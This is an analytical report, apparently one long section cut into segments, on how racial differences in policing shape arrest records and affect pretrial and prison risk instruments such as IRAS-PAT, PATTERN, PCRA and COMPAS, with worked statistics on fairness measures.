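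*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) cites two other analyses of the Pathways data, by Brame and colleagues in 2004 and by Piquero and Brame in 2008, that found no racial disparities in arrest. They deserve as much weight as Grunwald's study on whether Black subjects were arrested more. But Grunwald asked how much offending lay behind the arrests people had, and two groups could have the same number of arrests even if one had committed fewer offences. The contrast is still a reason for caution, because the evidence of bias in this one sample depends on which comparison a researcher makes.

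### From serious young offenders to other defendants

Courts had already found the Pathways subjects guilty of serious offences, so they were not typical of young people or even of defendants. If police and courts in those counties had acted more readily against Black teenagers, some Black teenagers would have entered the study after less offending than white teenagers. Black subjects would then tend to have committed fewer offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests, as in the example of the two groups with a 10% chance of arrest. In that case the bias is real, but part of it comes from how people got into the sample.

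In the wider population, the same effect can work in the opposite direction. Black Americans commit serious violence at a higher average rate, for reasons largely connected with where they live, so a Black person and a white person with one arrest for violence might not differ as the Pathways subjects did. The 30% estimate for violent offences should therefore not be applied to all defendants.

Arrest counts may also depend on the city, because police in Philadelphia and Phoenix may differ in how readily they arrest people. If the racial make-up of the two sites also differs, an analysis has to compare people within the same site to separate local police practice from treatment by race. Records that end in 2010 also come from a period of far more drug enforcement than today. Adult drug arrest rates in 2024 were about half those of 2019.

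Sampling people already in trouble with the law also has an advantage, because risk assessment instruments are used on people who have been arrested or convicted, and a survey of ordinary households would contain few people with several arrests. The Pathways results probably apply best to young defendants with substantial records. They provide little evidence about someone like Sierra DeWees, the Indiana teenager with no previous arrests, or about a 50-year-old whose arrests are decades old.

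### Drugs and traffic stops

Drug arrests and arrests after traffic stops depend heavily on whom officers choose to stop. People don't report their own cannabis possession, so officers usually have to stop and search someone to find it.

Black, white and Hispanic Americans use illegal drugs at roughly similar rates, according to the federal survey that Zilka and colleagues used for their drug estimates. In 2018, Black Americans were 1.2 times as likely as white Americans to use marijuana but 3.6 times as likely to be arrested for possessing it, according to an American Civil Liberties Union analysis cited by the Sentencing Project. That is about three times as many possession arrests per Black user as per white user.

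That is a much larger difference than Grunwald's estimate for drug offences, which would correspond to about 1.3 times as many arrests per offence if offences rose in proportion to arrests. The threefold figure covers marijuana possession in the whole population, while Grunwald's covers drug offences by young people whom the police already knew. The threefold figure is also cruder because it counts users rather than offences, so it misses how often people use the drug and whether they do so at home or on the street, where an officer is more likely to see them. It is therefore good evidence that arrests do not track the number of users, but it could overstate how differently police treat people who behave in the same way.

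Drug arrests have fallen since then as marijuana laws have changed, but the overall gap remains. Black people made up just over a quarter of drug arrests in 2019, about the same as their share of all adult arrests that year, so removing drug arrests would reduce each group's total by roughly the same proportion. The older arrests also stay on people's records unless a state clears them.

Enforcement can rise again just as quickly. FWD.us' *Arresting Progress* (2026), an advocacy group's analysis of FBI data, found that arrests rose between 2024 and 2025 by 6% for marijuana possession and by 3% for possession of other drugs. Vagrancy arrests rose by 44%, from 22,769 to 32,728, after several years near 20,000. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that cities could punish people for sleeping outdoors even when they had nowhere else to go. Four western states where a lower court had previously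 restricted such arrests accounted for more than half of the increase. Vagrancy itself probably did not grow by 44% in a year, and someone who slept outside in both years may have been arrested only in the second. This shows that arrests can change independently of people's conduct, but the analysis does not break the increases down by race, so it does not show who was most affected.

Traffic stops allow a rough check on conduct because some have an obvious cause. Charles Epp and colleagues studied stops in Kansas City in 2003 and 2004. They separated stops for dangerous driving, such as clear speeding or running a red light, from investigatory stops, where an officer uses something minor, like a broken light, as a reason to look into the driver. Stops for dangerous driving did not differ significantly by race, but investigatory stops did. Among drivers under 25, 28% of Black men had experienced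 an investigatory stop, compared with 17% of Black women, 13% of white men and 7% of white women. If Black drivers had simply driven worse, one would expect stops for dangerous driving to differ by race as well.

A later study of more than 20 million stops in North Carolina found a smaller difference. Investigatory stops made up 52% of stops of Black drivers and 44% of stops of white drivers. These are shares of each group's stops, so they don't measure how often each group was stopped.

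Another approach compares who gets stopped before and after sunset, because officers can see a driver's race less easily in the dark. The Stanford Open Policing Project did this with a collection of nearly 100 million stops and found that Black drivers made up a smaller share after dark, as one would expect if race affected some daytime stops. The agencies it covered stopped Black drivers, but not Hispanic drivers, more often than white drivers. National surveys that ask drivers about being stopped have found racial disparities only in some years. Overall, the evidence is stronger for a racial difference in some kinds of stop and some places than for a constant national difference.

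Racial differences in what happens after a stop are more consistent. In 2018 officers searched 3.6% of the white drivers they stopped, 6.2% of the Black drivers and 9.2% of the Hispanic drivers. Widra (2024) of the Prison Policy Initiative reports that in the federal survey for 2022, Black people were more than twice as likely as other groups to be searched or arrested during a traffic stop.

In many places, searches of Black and Hispanic drivers turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, which suggests that officers search Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker suspicion. This evidence is imperfect because average success rates can differ even when officers apply one standard to everyone, for instance if one group contains more drivers with drugs in plain view. Still, more searches can add more arrests to Black drivers' records even at a lower success rate. If officers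 found something in 25% of searches of white drivers and 20% of searches of Black drivers, the 2018 search rates would produce 9 finds per 1,000 stops of white drivers and about 12 per 1,000 stops of Black drivers.

Where police spend their time affects whom they are likely to stop. Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that officers spend disproportionate time in mainly Black city blocks, after allowing for population density and nearby homicides. The National Academies describe those measures of local crime as limited, so officers could be spending some of that extra time responding to crime that the study did not measure.

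In *The social foundations of racial inequalities in arrest over the life course*, Sampson and Neil studied the arrest histories of nearly 1,000 people from several generations of Chicago children. According to Society Today's *How Early-Life Conditions Shape Racial Disparities in Arrests*, they concluded that changing the early-life conditions of Black and Hispanic children could nearly eliminate the disparities. But a child who grows up in a poor neighbourhood may face both more pressure to offend and more police on the street, and an analysis that accounts for childhood conditions can count both as effects of those conditions. It can therefore explain why one group has more arrests without showing that police treatment contributes little or that each arrest represents the same amount of crime.

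## What does age at first arrest measure, and how does it differ by race?

Designers of risk instruments include age at first arrest because criminologists have long found that people who begin offending early tend to offend more often and for longer. On this reasoning, someone first arrested at 14 is more likely to keep offending than someone first arrested at 30.

Data from Indiana give some support for using age at first arrest to predict pretrial outcomes. Lowder and colleagues put all seven items of the IRAS-PAT, the state's pretrial instrument, into one model. Defendants first arrested before 33 had 1.4 times the odds of a new arrest and 1.65 times the odds of missing court, compared with those first arrested later. This is weak evidence about early onset, though, because the item doesn't distinguish a first arrest at 13 from one at 32.

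### Three ages in one item

For anyone who has offended before their first arrest, that arrest comes at an age with two parts:

age at first arrest = age at first offence + years from that offence to the first arrest

Only the age at first offence measures the onset of offending. The time between first offence and first arrest depends on how often the person offends and how likely each offence is to lead to an arrest.

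Suppose two people each commit one offence a year from the age of 15. One has a 10% chance of arrest for each offence and the other a 20% chance. On average, the person with the lower chance is first arrested at the tenth offence, at age 24, and the other at the fifth, at age 19. Their average ages at first arrest differ by five years, although they started offending at the same age and offended at the same rate.

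The resulting score gap depends on the instrument's age cutoff. The table shows the share of people who would have a first arrest before various ages if they kept offending at this rate.

| Chance of arrest per offence | Before 18 | Before 24 | Before 33 | Mean age at first arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 61% | 85% | 24 |
| 20% | 49% | 87% | 98% | 19 |

An item that gave a point for a first arrest before age 18 would give it to 22 more people per hundred in the more heavily policed group than in the other group. With Indiana's cut-off of age 33, the difference is 13 per hundred, because most people in both groups have been arrested by then. Differences in how police treat teenagers therefore affect the Indiana item less than they would affect an item that counts only juvenile arrests.

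Current age also affects the item, because age at first arrest can't be higher than current age. For a person with no earlier arrests, the two are the same, which is how 18-year-old Sierra DeWees got her point. A 40-year-old who shoplifted from age 15 but wasn't arrested until 34 gets no point, while a 30-year-old arrested for a first offence gets one.

For the 54% of defendants in the Indiana sample who were under 33, the item recorded only that they were young. Consistent with this, just 0.1% of them had a total score of zero, compared with 8% of older defendants.

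Being under 33 did little by itself to predict a new arrest. About 18.5% of defendants under 33 had one, compared with 17.9% of older defendants. Age at first arrest probably gets its predictive value from the older group, where it identifies people who reached 33 without an arrest, so it would be closer to a measure of having a short record than of starting young.

### How early records begin

The best national figures come from a survey that has followed a group of young Americans since 1997 and records the arrests they report, except those for minor traffic offenses. *Demographic Patterns of Cumulative Arrest Prevalence by Ages 18 and 23* (Brame, Bushway and colleagues, 2014) uses it to estimate how many people had ever been arrested. Its white category includes everyone who was neither Black nor Hispanic.

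| Group | Any arrest by 18 | Any arrest by 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 30% | 49% |
| Hispanic men | 26% | 44% |
| White men | 22% | 38% |
| Black women | 12% | 18% |
| Hispanic women | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 12% | 20% |

The gap between Black and white men was 8 percentage points by 18 (95% confidence interval 3 to 13) and 11 points by 23 (5 to 17). Hispanic men did not differ significantly from either group, and the study found no discernible racial differences among women. Arrest information was missing for 16% of the sample by age 23, so the gap between Black and white men could disappear if, among those with missing data, white men had unusually many arrests and Black men unusually few. Brame and colleagues consider that highly unlikely.

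Risk instruments score people who have already been arrested. Of the men in the survey who had been arrested by age 23, about 61% of Black men, 60% of Hispanic men and 57% of white men had been arrested by 18. The racial difference in how early these men were first arrested therefore looks smaller than the racial difference in whether men were arrested at all.

California's arrest register shows a similar pattern among younger people. Raphael and Rozo (2016), in *Racial Disparities in the Acquisition of Juvenile Arrest Records*, an early version of their 2019 article, studied arrests of 11- to 17-year-olds between 2001 and 2012. The average age at first arrest was 14.6 for Black youths, 14.8 for Hispanic youths and 14.9 for white youths.

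These averages don't show that police treated the groups alike. In the example of the two people who offend from 15, the average age at first arrest among those arrested before 18 is 15.9 at either chance of arrest, even though one group has nearly twice as many such arrests. An average for juveniles leaves out everyone who was first arrested later or never arrested, and lighter enforcement affects those people most.

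### Booking, citation or a call home

Whether a teenager's arrest starts an official record depends on what the officer does next. The officer can book the teenager, which means taking them to a detention facility, photographing them and recording their fingerprints. The officer can instead issue a citation, which is a notice to appear in court, or settle the matter informally, perhaps by calling the parents. Booked arrests go into state and federal criminal history files, but arrests handled in the other ways often don't.

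In California, police booked 46% of Black youths at their first arrest, 36% of Hispanic youths and 30% of white youths. Among teenagers with at least four arrests, police booked 49% of white youths at their fourth arrest, only slightly more than the 46% of Black youths they booked at their first.

Raphael and Rozo also estimated how many Californians born between 1990 and 1993 had an arrest before they turned 18.

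| Group | Any juvenile arrest | Booked juvenile arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 62% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 28% | 13% |
| White | 20% | 8% |

The 62% figure is about double the share of Black men who reported an arrest by 18 in the national survey, even though it includes women, who have fewer arrests. Some of the difference is probably error. The register has no fingerprint numbers, so the researchers matched arrests by name and date of birth, and a misspelt name can cause one person to be counted as two. Some police forces also record Hispanic people as white, which raises the white figure and lowers the Hispanic one. The survey may miss arrests too, because respondents may forget or leave out one that ended with a call home. The gap between Black and white youths runs in the same direction in both sources but differs in size.

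Part of the Black-white gap in booking reflects what police arrested people for. Among first arrests, the gap was 16 percentage points. It fell to 10 when Raphael and Rozo compared youths of the same age and sex on the same charge, and to 4 when they also compared youths within the same police agency. The Hispanic-white gap was 6 points. It rose to 8 when they took the charge into account, and fell to 2 when they also compared youths within the same agency.

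The 4-point gap is the best guide to whether an individual officer treats Black and white teenagers differently, but the 10-point gap is more relevant to a risk score. Agencies in places with large Black and Hispanic populations booked youths of every race more often, so a Black teenager was more likely to get a record partly because of where the arrest happened. Treating that record as a sign of early offending introduces the same error into a risk score whether the difference comes from the officer or the agency.

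A difference of 10 percentage points in the chance of being booked after an arrest could change the age at first arrest on a person's record. Suppose police arrest two teenagers once a year each, and book one 40% of the time and the other 30%. On average, the first booking would come about ten months earlier for the teenager with the 40% chance.

The charge is an imperfect control for conduct, because two burglaries can differ in seriousness and officers have some choice over what to charge. Raphael and Rozo checked this by looking at how booking rates changed at the 18th birthday, when officers lose much of their discretion. For drug felonies, the booking rate for white youths jumped by nearly 30 percentage points. The jump was 14 or 15 points smaller for Black youths and 12 or 13 points smaller for Hispanic youths, so the racial gaps in booking narrowed sharply. Gaps caused by unrecorded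 differences in seriousness should have continued past the birthday. This is fairly good evidence that discretion delayed white youths' first official records, at least for felonies. The gaps narrowed little for misdemeanours, which made up more than half of juvenile arrests.

An early booking can also lengthen a person's later record. People first arrested just after turning 18 were more likely to be booked than people first arrested just before, and they were also more likely to be booked at their next arrest. Raphael and Rozo use this comparison to estimate that one booking raises the chance of booking at the next arrest by 11 percentage points. The estimate was 24 points before they accounted for the charges, so it depends a good deal on the model.

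Booking decisions explain only part of the racial difference in juvenile records. If police had booked Black youths at the same rates as white youths, the share of Black youths with a booked arrest would have been 24% instead of 34%, still three times the white share. The rest of the difference comes mainly from police arresting a larger share of Black youths. The register does not measure undetected offending, so it cannot show how much of the difference in arrests reflects a difference in offending.

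Surveys that ask about both conduct and police contact help show how much of the racial difference in early records reflects offending, but they don't settle the question. Conduct explained only part of the gap among the eighth graders Crutchfield and colleagues studied. Tests that hold self-reported delinquency constant in the national survey Brame and colleagues used have produced mixed evidence of racial disadvantage in arrest. Some of the difference probably remains after accounting for offending, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

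### Two studies in Indiana

The reports by Lowder and colleagues are the most direct test of whether age at first arrest predicts equally well for Black and white defendants. The 2022 report included only Black defendants (1,408) and white defendants (5,511) in 12 counties. Black and white defendants had almost the same average scores (3.52 and 3.48) and rates of new arrest (18.5% and 18.2%). Black defendants missed court slightly more often (16.1% against 13.8%).

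The instrument nonetheless ranked Black defendants less accurately. The table compares the AUCs with those in the 2020 report, in which Lowder and colleagues studied 689 Black and 2,850 white defendants in five counties. "Any arrest" includes bookings without a new charge.

| Outcome | Black, 2020 | White, 2020 | Black, 2022 | White, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
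| New arrest | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Any arrest | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

All three gaps were statistically significant in 2020. By 2022 the gap for failure to appear had shrunk and was no longer significant, but the gap for any arrest was still 0.10. The five counties in the first report are among the twelve in the second, so the samples probably overlap heavily and the second report does not independently confirm the first.

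The weaker ranking is visible in the 2022 arrest rates at each risk level.

| Risk level | Black defendants with any arrest | White defendants with any arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Moderate | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| High | 40.2% | 50.2% |

White defendants rated high risk were arrested at nearly four times the rate of those rated low risk, but among Black defendants the high-risk rate was only about twice the low-risk rate. Relative to white defendants with the same rating, the instrument overstated the risk of high-rated Black defendants and understated the risk of low-rated ones. Black defendants' scores were clustered more closely around the middle, which tends to lower an AUC but would not by itself produce different arrest rates at the same risk level. The racial difference persisted when the researchers weighted the white defendants to resemble the Black defendants in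 age, sex, county, charges, total score and time in the community.

To look for the cause, the researchers tested the items separately in each racial group. These are the 2022 results for age at first arrest as a predictor of any arrest, with the other items held constant.

| Group | Defendants | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,287 | 1.22 | 0.64 to 2.36 |
| White, all | 4,928 | 1.51 | 1.17 to 1.95 |
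| White, weighted to resemble Black defendants | 4,928 | 1.43 | 0.86 to 2.39 |
| White, random sample of similar size | 1,295 | 1.73 | 1.00 to 2.98 |

Age at first arrest was a statistically significant predictor among all white defendants and, barely, in the smaller random sample. It was never significant among Black defendants. Lowder and colleagues suggest that it may be less useful for Black defendants because police arrest Black youths at younger ages and an early arrest may reflect exposure to the justice system more than risk.

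The explanation is plausible, but these results don't show that the item predicts differently for Black and white defendants. The interval for Black defendants includes both an odds ratio of 1, meaning no association, and all three estimates for white defendants. The data are therefore compatible both with the item having no predictive value for Black defendants and with it predicting as well for them as for white defendants. When the researchers weighted the white sample to resemble the Black one, the item wasn't significant for white defendants either.

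The proper way to compare the groups is to test whether their odds ratios differ from each other, not whether each one differs from 1. Researchers do this by adding an interaction between race and the item to a model that includes both groups. In the weighted model for any arrest, the interaction was 0.85, so the odds ratio for Black defendants was 0.85 times the one for white defendants. The confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.88, so the odds ratio for Black defendants could be less than half the one for white defendants or nearly twice as large. For new arrests, the interaction was in the opposite direction, at 1.45, and was also far from significant.

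The study is therefore too imprecise to show whether the item works equally well for Black and white defendants. One reason may be that few Black defendants had a first arrest at 33 or later, leaving a small group for comparison. The interval was wider for Black defendants even though the study had similar numbers of Black and white defendants. Because the cut-off is 33, no analysis of this item can show whether a first arrest at 14 rather than 20 means the same thing in each group.

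The 2020 report had the same pattern. Age at first arrest was significant in some models for white defendants and in none for Black defendants, and its interaction with race was not significant for any outcome.

Other items did show significant interactions with race, but the items differed between reports. In 2020, three or more past incarcerations and unstable housing predicted arrest less strongly for Black defendants. In the 2022 weighted model, it was unemployment instead. That model tested 27 interactions, nine for each of three outcomes. One or two would probably reach significance by chance, and two did. The reports are therefore good evidence that the IRAS-PAT ranks Black defendants less accurately by risk of arrest, but they are poor evidence of which item is responsible.

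### Why the federal prison tool dropped the item

The federal government removed age at first arrest from one of its instruments, PATTERN, without waiting for such evidence. The Justice Department released PATTERN in July 2019 to estimate the risk that federal prisoners will reoffend, and a lower score can reduce their time in secure custody. During the public consultation that followed, critics argued that the tool could perpetuate racial disparities in the justice system.

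In January 2020 the Department of Justice dropped "age of first arrest/conviction" and an item on whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. The department's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) describes both as measures that "might be associated with bias, especially racial bias". The changes reduced predictive accuracy by about 1%, a loss the department and its independent review committee accepted if it prevented "the actual or perceived perpetuation of any bias".

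| AUC for general recidivism, men | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| White | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Black | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hispanic | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Rounded to two decimal places, the AUC fell by 0.01 for white men and did not change for Black or Hispanic men. A difference of 0.01 can come from rounding, and the department changed several other items at the same time, adding credit for periods without disciplinary infractions and regrouping the prison programmes that count. The results therefore don't establish that age at first arrest had been useful only for white prisoners. AUCs also don't measure whether the gap in average scores between Black and white prisoners narrowed, which was closer to what the critics had asked for.

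The department removed age at first arrest because the item might be biased, but it gave no comparison of racial groups to test this. The removal is therefore better understood as a precaution than as a finding of bias. The department did compare groups when critics said that counting violations of supervised release as recidivism would disadvantage Black and Hispanic people. It found that 7.9% of white, 7.3% of Black and 7.5% of Hispanic former prisoners had such a violation as their only recidivism, and it kept the measure.

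The revised PATTERN still scores a prisoner's criminal history and their age at the time of assessment, which does not depend on when they were first arrested. But a teenage arrest can still affect the overall score if it led to an entry that counts towards the criminal history score.

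## What do tests against rearrest find when results are split by race?

A well-known defence of risk assessment comes from a test of the PCRA, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, compared officers' scores with later arrest records. Lowenkamp worked for the office that built the PCRA. The abstract gives a sample of 34,794 people, but the main analyses used 33,074, with each Black person paired with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence.

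Over an average of nearly three years, 31% of the Black group and 24% of the white group were rearrested, including 9% and 6% for violent offences. Black and white people with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Among those rated moderate risk, for example, 16% of Black people and 14% of white people were rearrested for violence. The AUC for violent arrest was 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for white people.

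This result depends partly on a strict test of significance. Skeem and Lowenkamp counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand, because in a sample this size even trivial differences pass the usual threshold of one in twenty. Two small racial differences in how scores related to any arrest would have passed the usual threshold.

The matching matters more, because the people officers supervise aren't matched. Black people under federal supervision were younger on average than white people, and being young raises the risk of arrest. In the full group of 48,475, white people had 19% lower odds of any new arrest than Black people with the same score, and 26% lower odds of a violent one. The PCRA therefore overstated white people's risk of rearrest relative to Black people's, whereas its critics had feared it would overstate Black people's risk.

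### The score gap

Black people in the matched sample averaged 7.37 points out of 18, and white people 6.23. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups (the pooled standard deviation). Here the spread was about 3.32 points:

d = (7.37 − 6.23) / 3.32 = 0.34

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen Black person would outscore a randomly chosen white person about 60% of the time. If 10% of white people scored above a cut-off, about 17% of Black people would too. In the full group, where d was 0.56, about 24% of Black people would score above a cut-off that 10% of white people exceeded.

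Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap in the matched sample, or about three quarters of a point. It makes up 9 of the 18 possible points. The number of prior arrests (d = 0.41) and past violent offences (d = 0.36) contributed most. Work and education accounted for another 28%, while substance abuse, attitudes and social ties added almost nothing.

### Proxy or mediator?

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that criminal history has become a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp disagree, using a strict definition of a proxy from Kraemer and colleagues. Under that definition, criminal history would be a proxy for race only if race alone predicted arrest better than criminal history did, or better than the two together. In their data, the correlation with later violent arrest was 0.21 for criminal history and 0.05 for race.

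They conclude that criminal history is instead a mediator, a variable that lies on the path between two others. Mediation analysis splits the association between race and later arrest into two parts:

total = indirect + direct

The indirect part is the link between race and criminal history multiplied by the link between criminal history and later arrest, holding race constant. The direct part is the association between race and later arrest that remains after accounting for criminal history. For violent arrest, the indirect part was 0.29 in size and the direct part was 0.09, so criminal history accounted for 0.29 / 0.38, or 76%, of the total.

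This is good evidence against the claim that criminal history predicts arrest only because it reveals race. But critics can accept that and still object that police records reflect enforcement as well as conduct. Mediation analysis cannot separate enforcement from conduct when both the record and the outcome are arrests.

Suppose everyone offends at the same rate, but in each of two periods police arrest 80% of residents in some neighbourhoods and 20% in the others. If 60% of Black people and 30% of white people live in the heavily policed neighbourhoods, then 56% of Black people and 38% of white people will be arrested in the first period, and the same shares in the second. Within each race, people arrested in the first period are 32 to 35 percentage points more likely to be arrested in the second, because they are more likely to live in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Criminal history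 therefore meets every condition for a mediator, and the analysis would attribute about a third of the racial gap in later arrests to it, even though Black and white people offend at the same rate.

Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipated the charge of "bias predicting bias" and gave three main answers. The first is that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for Black and white people, though it predicted any arrest somewhat better for white people. Criminal history would also predict about equally well in the neighbourhood example, so this finding doesn't rule out an effect of enforcement. They also found that work, drug problems and the other non-criminal items improved predictions of violent arrest. This makes it unlikely that the score merely reproduces old police decisions, but it doesn't show that an arrest record reflects the same conduct in both groups.

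The best defence of testing scores against rearrest is that similar instruments also predict offences people report themselves, so scores track conduct to some degree. But a score could track conduct within each race and still overstate one group's offending relative to the other's. Using violent arrest as the main outcome also helps, since police have less discretion over robberies and assaults than over drug offences.

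### The COMPAS dispute

For *Machine Bias*, which the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of the people COMPAS had marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again.

COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new charge, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium- or high-risk score. Among defendants with a new charge, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score.

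Angwin and colleagues also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later record. They presented this as the effect of race, but it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the comparison left out family, work, schooling and housing, which COMPAS also covers.

The developer, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, reports that Northpointe and some independent scholars defended COMPAS on the grounds that it predicted about equally well for each racial group. Northpointe relied on calibration (similar rearrest rates at the same score) and ProPublica on error rates, so both sets of figures could be correct.

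### Why the two standards conflict

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that an instrument generally cannot meet both standards when groups have different rearrest rates. The proof treats the instrument as having two levels, high and low risk, and uses four quantities. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, and let precision be the share of high-rated people who have one. The miss rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the instrument rated low. The false positive rate then follows:

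false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If an instrument has the same precision and miss rate in two groups, but the share of people with a new arrest (p) differs, its false positive rates must also differ unless it produces no false positives. The people it correctly rates high make up p × (1 − miss rate) of a group. Multiplying that share by (1 − precision) / precision gives the share of the group wrongly rated high. Dividing the result by 1 − p gives the false positive rate, which is the share of people without a new arrest who were rated high.

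| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high, new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 17% (120 of 700) |

A court could try to close the gap in false positive rates by rating fewer people in Group A as high risk. To lower that group's rate to 17% while keeping precision at 60%, the instrument could flag only about 86 people wrongly and 129 correctly. It would then miss 74% of the people in Group A who have a new arrest, compared with 40% in Group B. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 40% instead would mean flagging 280 people wrongly. Keeping precision at 60% would then require 420 correct flags, which is impossible because only 300 people in Group B have a new arrest.

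A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence that an instrument exaggerates one group's risk. Its mistakes still affect the groups unequally, since people in Group A who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk. The proof also takes rearrest rates as given. If Group A has more arrests only because police watch it more closely, the arithmetic is the same, but the difference in false positive rates does not reflect a difference in behaviour.

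### 175,000 defendants in New York City

Picard and colleagues, at the Center for Court Innovation, wanted to know whether ProPublica's finding was peculiar to COMPAS or to Broward County. They built an instrument purely for research and applied it to more than 175,000 Black, Hispanic and white people arrested in New York City in 2015. It had nine items, covering criminal history, current charges, age and sex. This is the share with a new arrest within two years:

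| Risk level | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Low | 25% | 19% | 17% |
| Moderate | 39% | 33% | 26% |
| Moderate-high | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| High | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| All | 43% | 34% | 26% |

The AUCs were close, at 0.72 for Black defendants, 0.74 for Hispanic defendants and 0.72 for white defendants. If judges had detained everyone in the top two risk levels, they would have detained 37% of Black defendants, 29% of Hispanic defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, the figures were 23%, 17% and 10%.

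The pattern of false positives, which was harsh on Black defendants, therefore recurred with a different instrument in a different place. But the instrument did not overstate Black defendants' risk of rearrest compared with white defendants', and by the standard of calibration it was slightly lenient towards them. At every level, Black defendants had a new arrest at least as often as white defendants with the same label, and at the moderate level the gap was 13 percentage points. The published figures imply that about 65% of the Black defendants in the top two levels had a new arrest, compared with 61% of the Hispanic defendants and 59% of the white defendants.

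The two-year period makes detention look more justified than it was. Only 36% of the defendants with a new arrest were rearrested before their original case ended, and detention before trial could not have prevented the later arrests. Counting only arrests before the case ended would turn many of the instrument's apparently correct predictions of rearrest into false positives.

### Equally qualified defendants

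Pretrial tests are also limited because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges detained 27% of the New York City defendants studied in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020). A test that uses only released defendants could mislead if judges choose whom to release differently depending on defendants' race.

Arnold and colleagues analysed 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on criminal records and current charges, but not race, ethnicity or sex, and had it recommend release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. They compared its recommendations for "equally qualified" Black and white defendants. Two defendants are equally qualified if both would miss court or have a new arrest after release, or if neither would. Their charges, records and predicted risks can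 differ.

New York assigns judges to bail hearings by a rotating calendar, so the 268 judges saw broadly similar defendants, but some released many more than others. Arnold and colleagues used these differences to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Misconduct among released defendants rises with a judge's leniency, because strict judges release mainly the safest defendants. Separately by race, they plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

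The trend implied that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or have a new arrest if judges released every defendant. The same method estimated that 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants would do so and would also be released by the algorithm. Dividing each group's second percentage by its first gives the algorithm's release rate among defendants who would miss court or be arrested again, which is 65% for white defendants (22.6 / 34.6). A similar calculation gives the release rate among defendants who would do neither.

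| If released, the defendant would | White, release recommended | Black, release recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither miss court nor have a new arrest | about 85% | about 83% | 2.5 points |
| Miss court or have a new arrest | about 65% | about 49% | 16 points |

About 39% of all defendants belong in the second row. Weighting the two gaps accordingly gives the main result, which is that the algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for equally qualified Black defendants. This is about three quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points. Estimates ranged from 7.9 to 8.6 points depending on how the trend was extended. A simpler model inspired by the PSA had a gap of 6.7 points.

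Most of the gap between Black and white defendants comes from those who would go on to miss court or have a new arrest. In that group, the algorithm would release a larger share of white defendants than of Black defendants. The gap among defendants who would do neither was small, and at the city's actual release rate it was not statistically significant.

Arnold and colleagues call the 8-point gap discrimination, in a broad sense that includes accurate predictions based on facts correlated with race. Because the two groups' misconduct rates differ, even a well-calibrated algorithm would usually show some gap. This algorithm wasn't calibrated, but its error favored Black defendants, since white defendants tended to have less misconduct than Black defendants with the same recommendation. Someone who judges fairness by calibration could therefore accept all the figures and still not call the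 gap discrimination.

The adjustment for detained defendants made little difference; the gap was 1.2 points smaller when calculated from released defendants alone. This suggests that leaving out detained defendants does not greatly distort other tests on New York data, though judges elsewhere may differ in whom they release. The definition of "qualified" is a larger concern because it relies partly on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some Black defendants would count as less qualified than white defendants who behave the same way.

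### The latest results for PATTERN

The First Step Act, the 2018 law behind the federal prison tool PATTERN, requires a review of the tool every year. The latest revalidation listed in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, from August 2024. It followed 40,293 people for three years after their release in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. General recidivism means any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody.

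The reviewers compared each group's recidivism with that of white people who had the same score. A negative number in the table means that the group had less recidivism than those white people, so PATTERN overpredicted its risk. A positive number means underprediction. All figures are in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Group | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
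|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6* | +4.9* | −7.9* | +1.6* |
| Hispanic | −4.3* | +1.3* | −4.4* | +0.9 |
| Native American | +12.5* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +2.2 |
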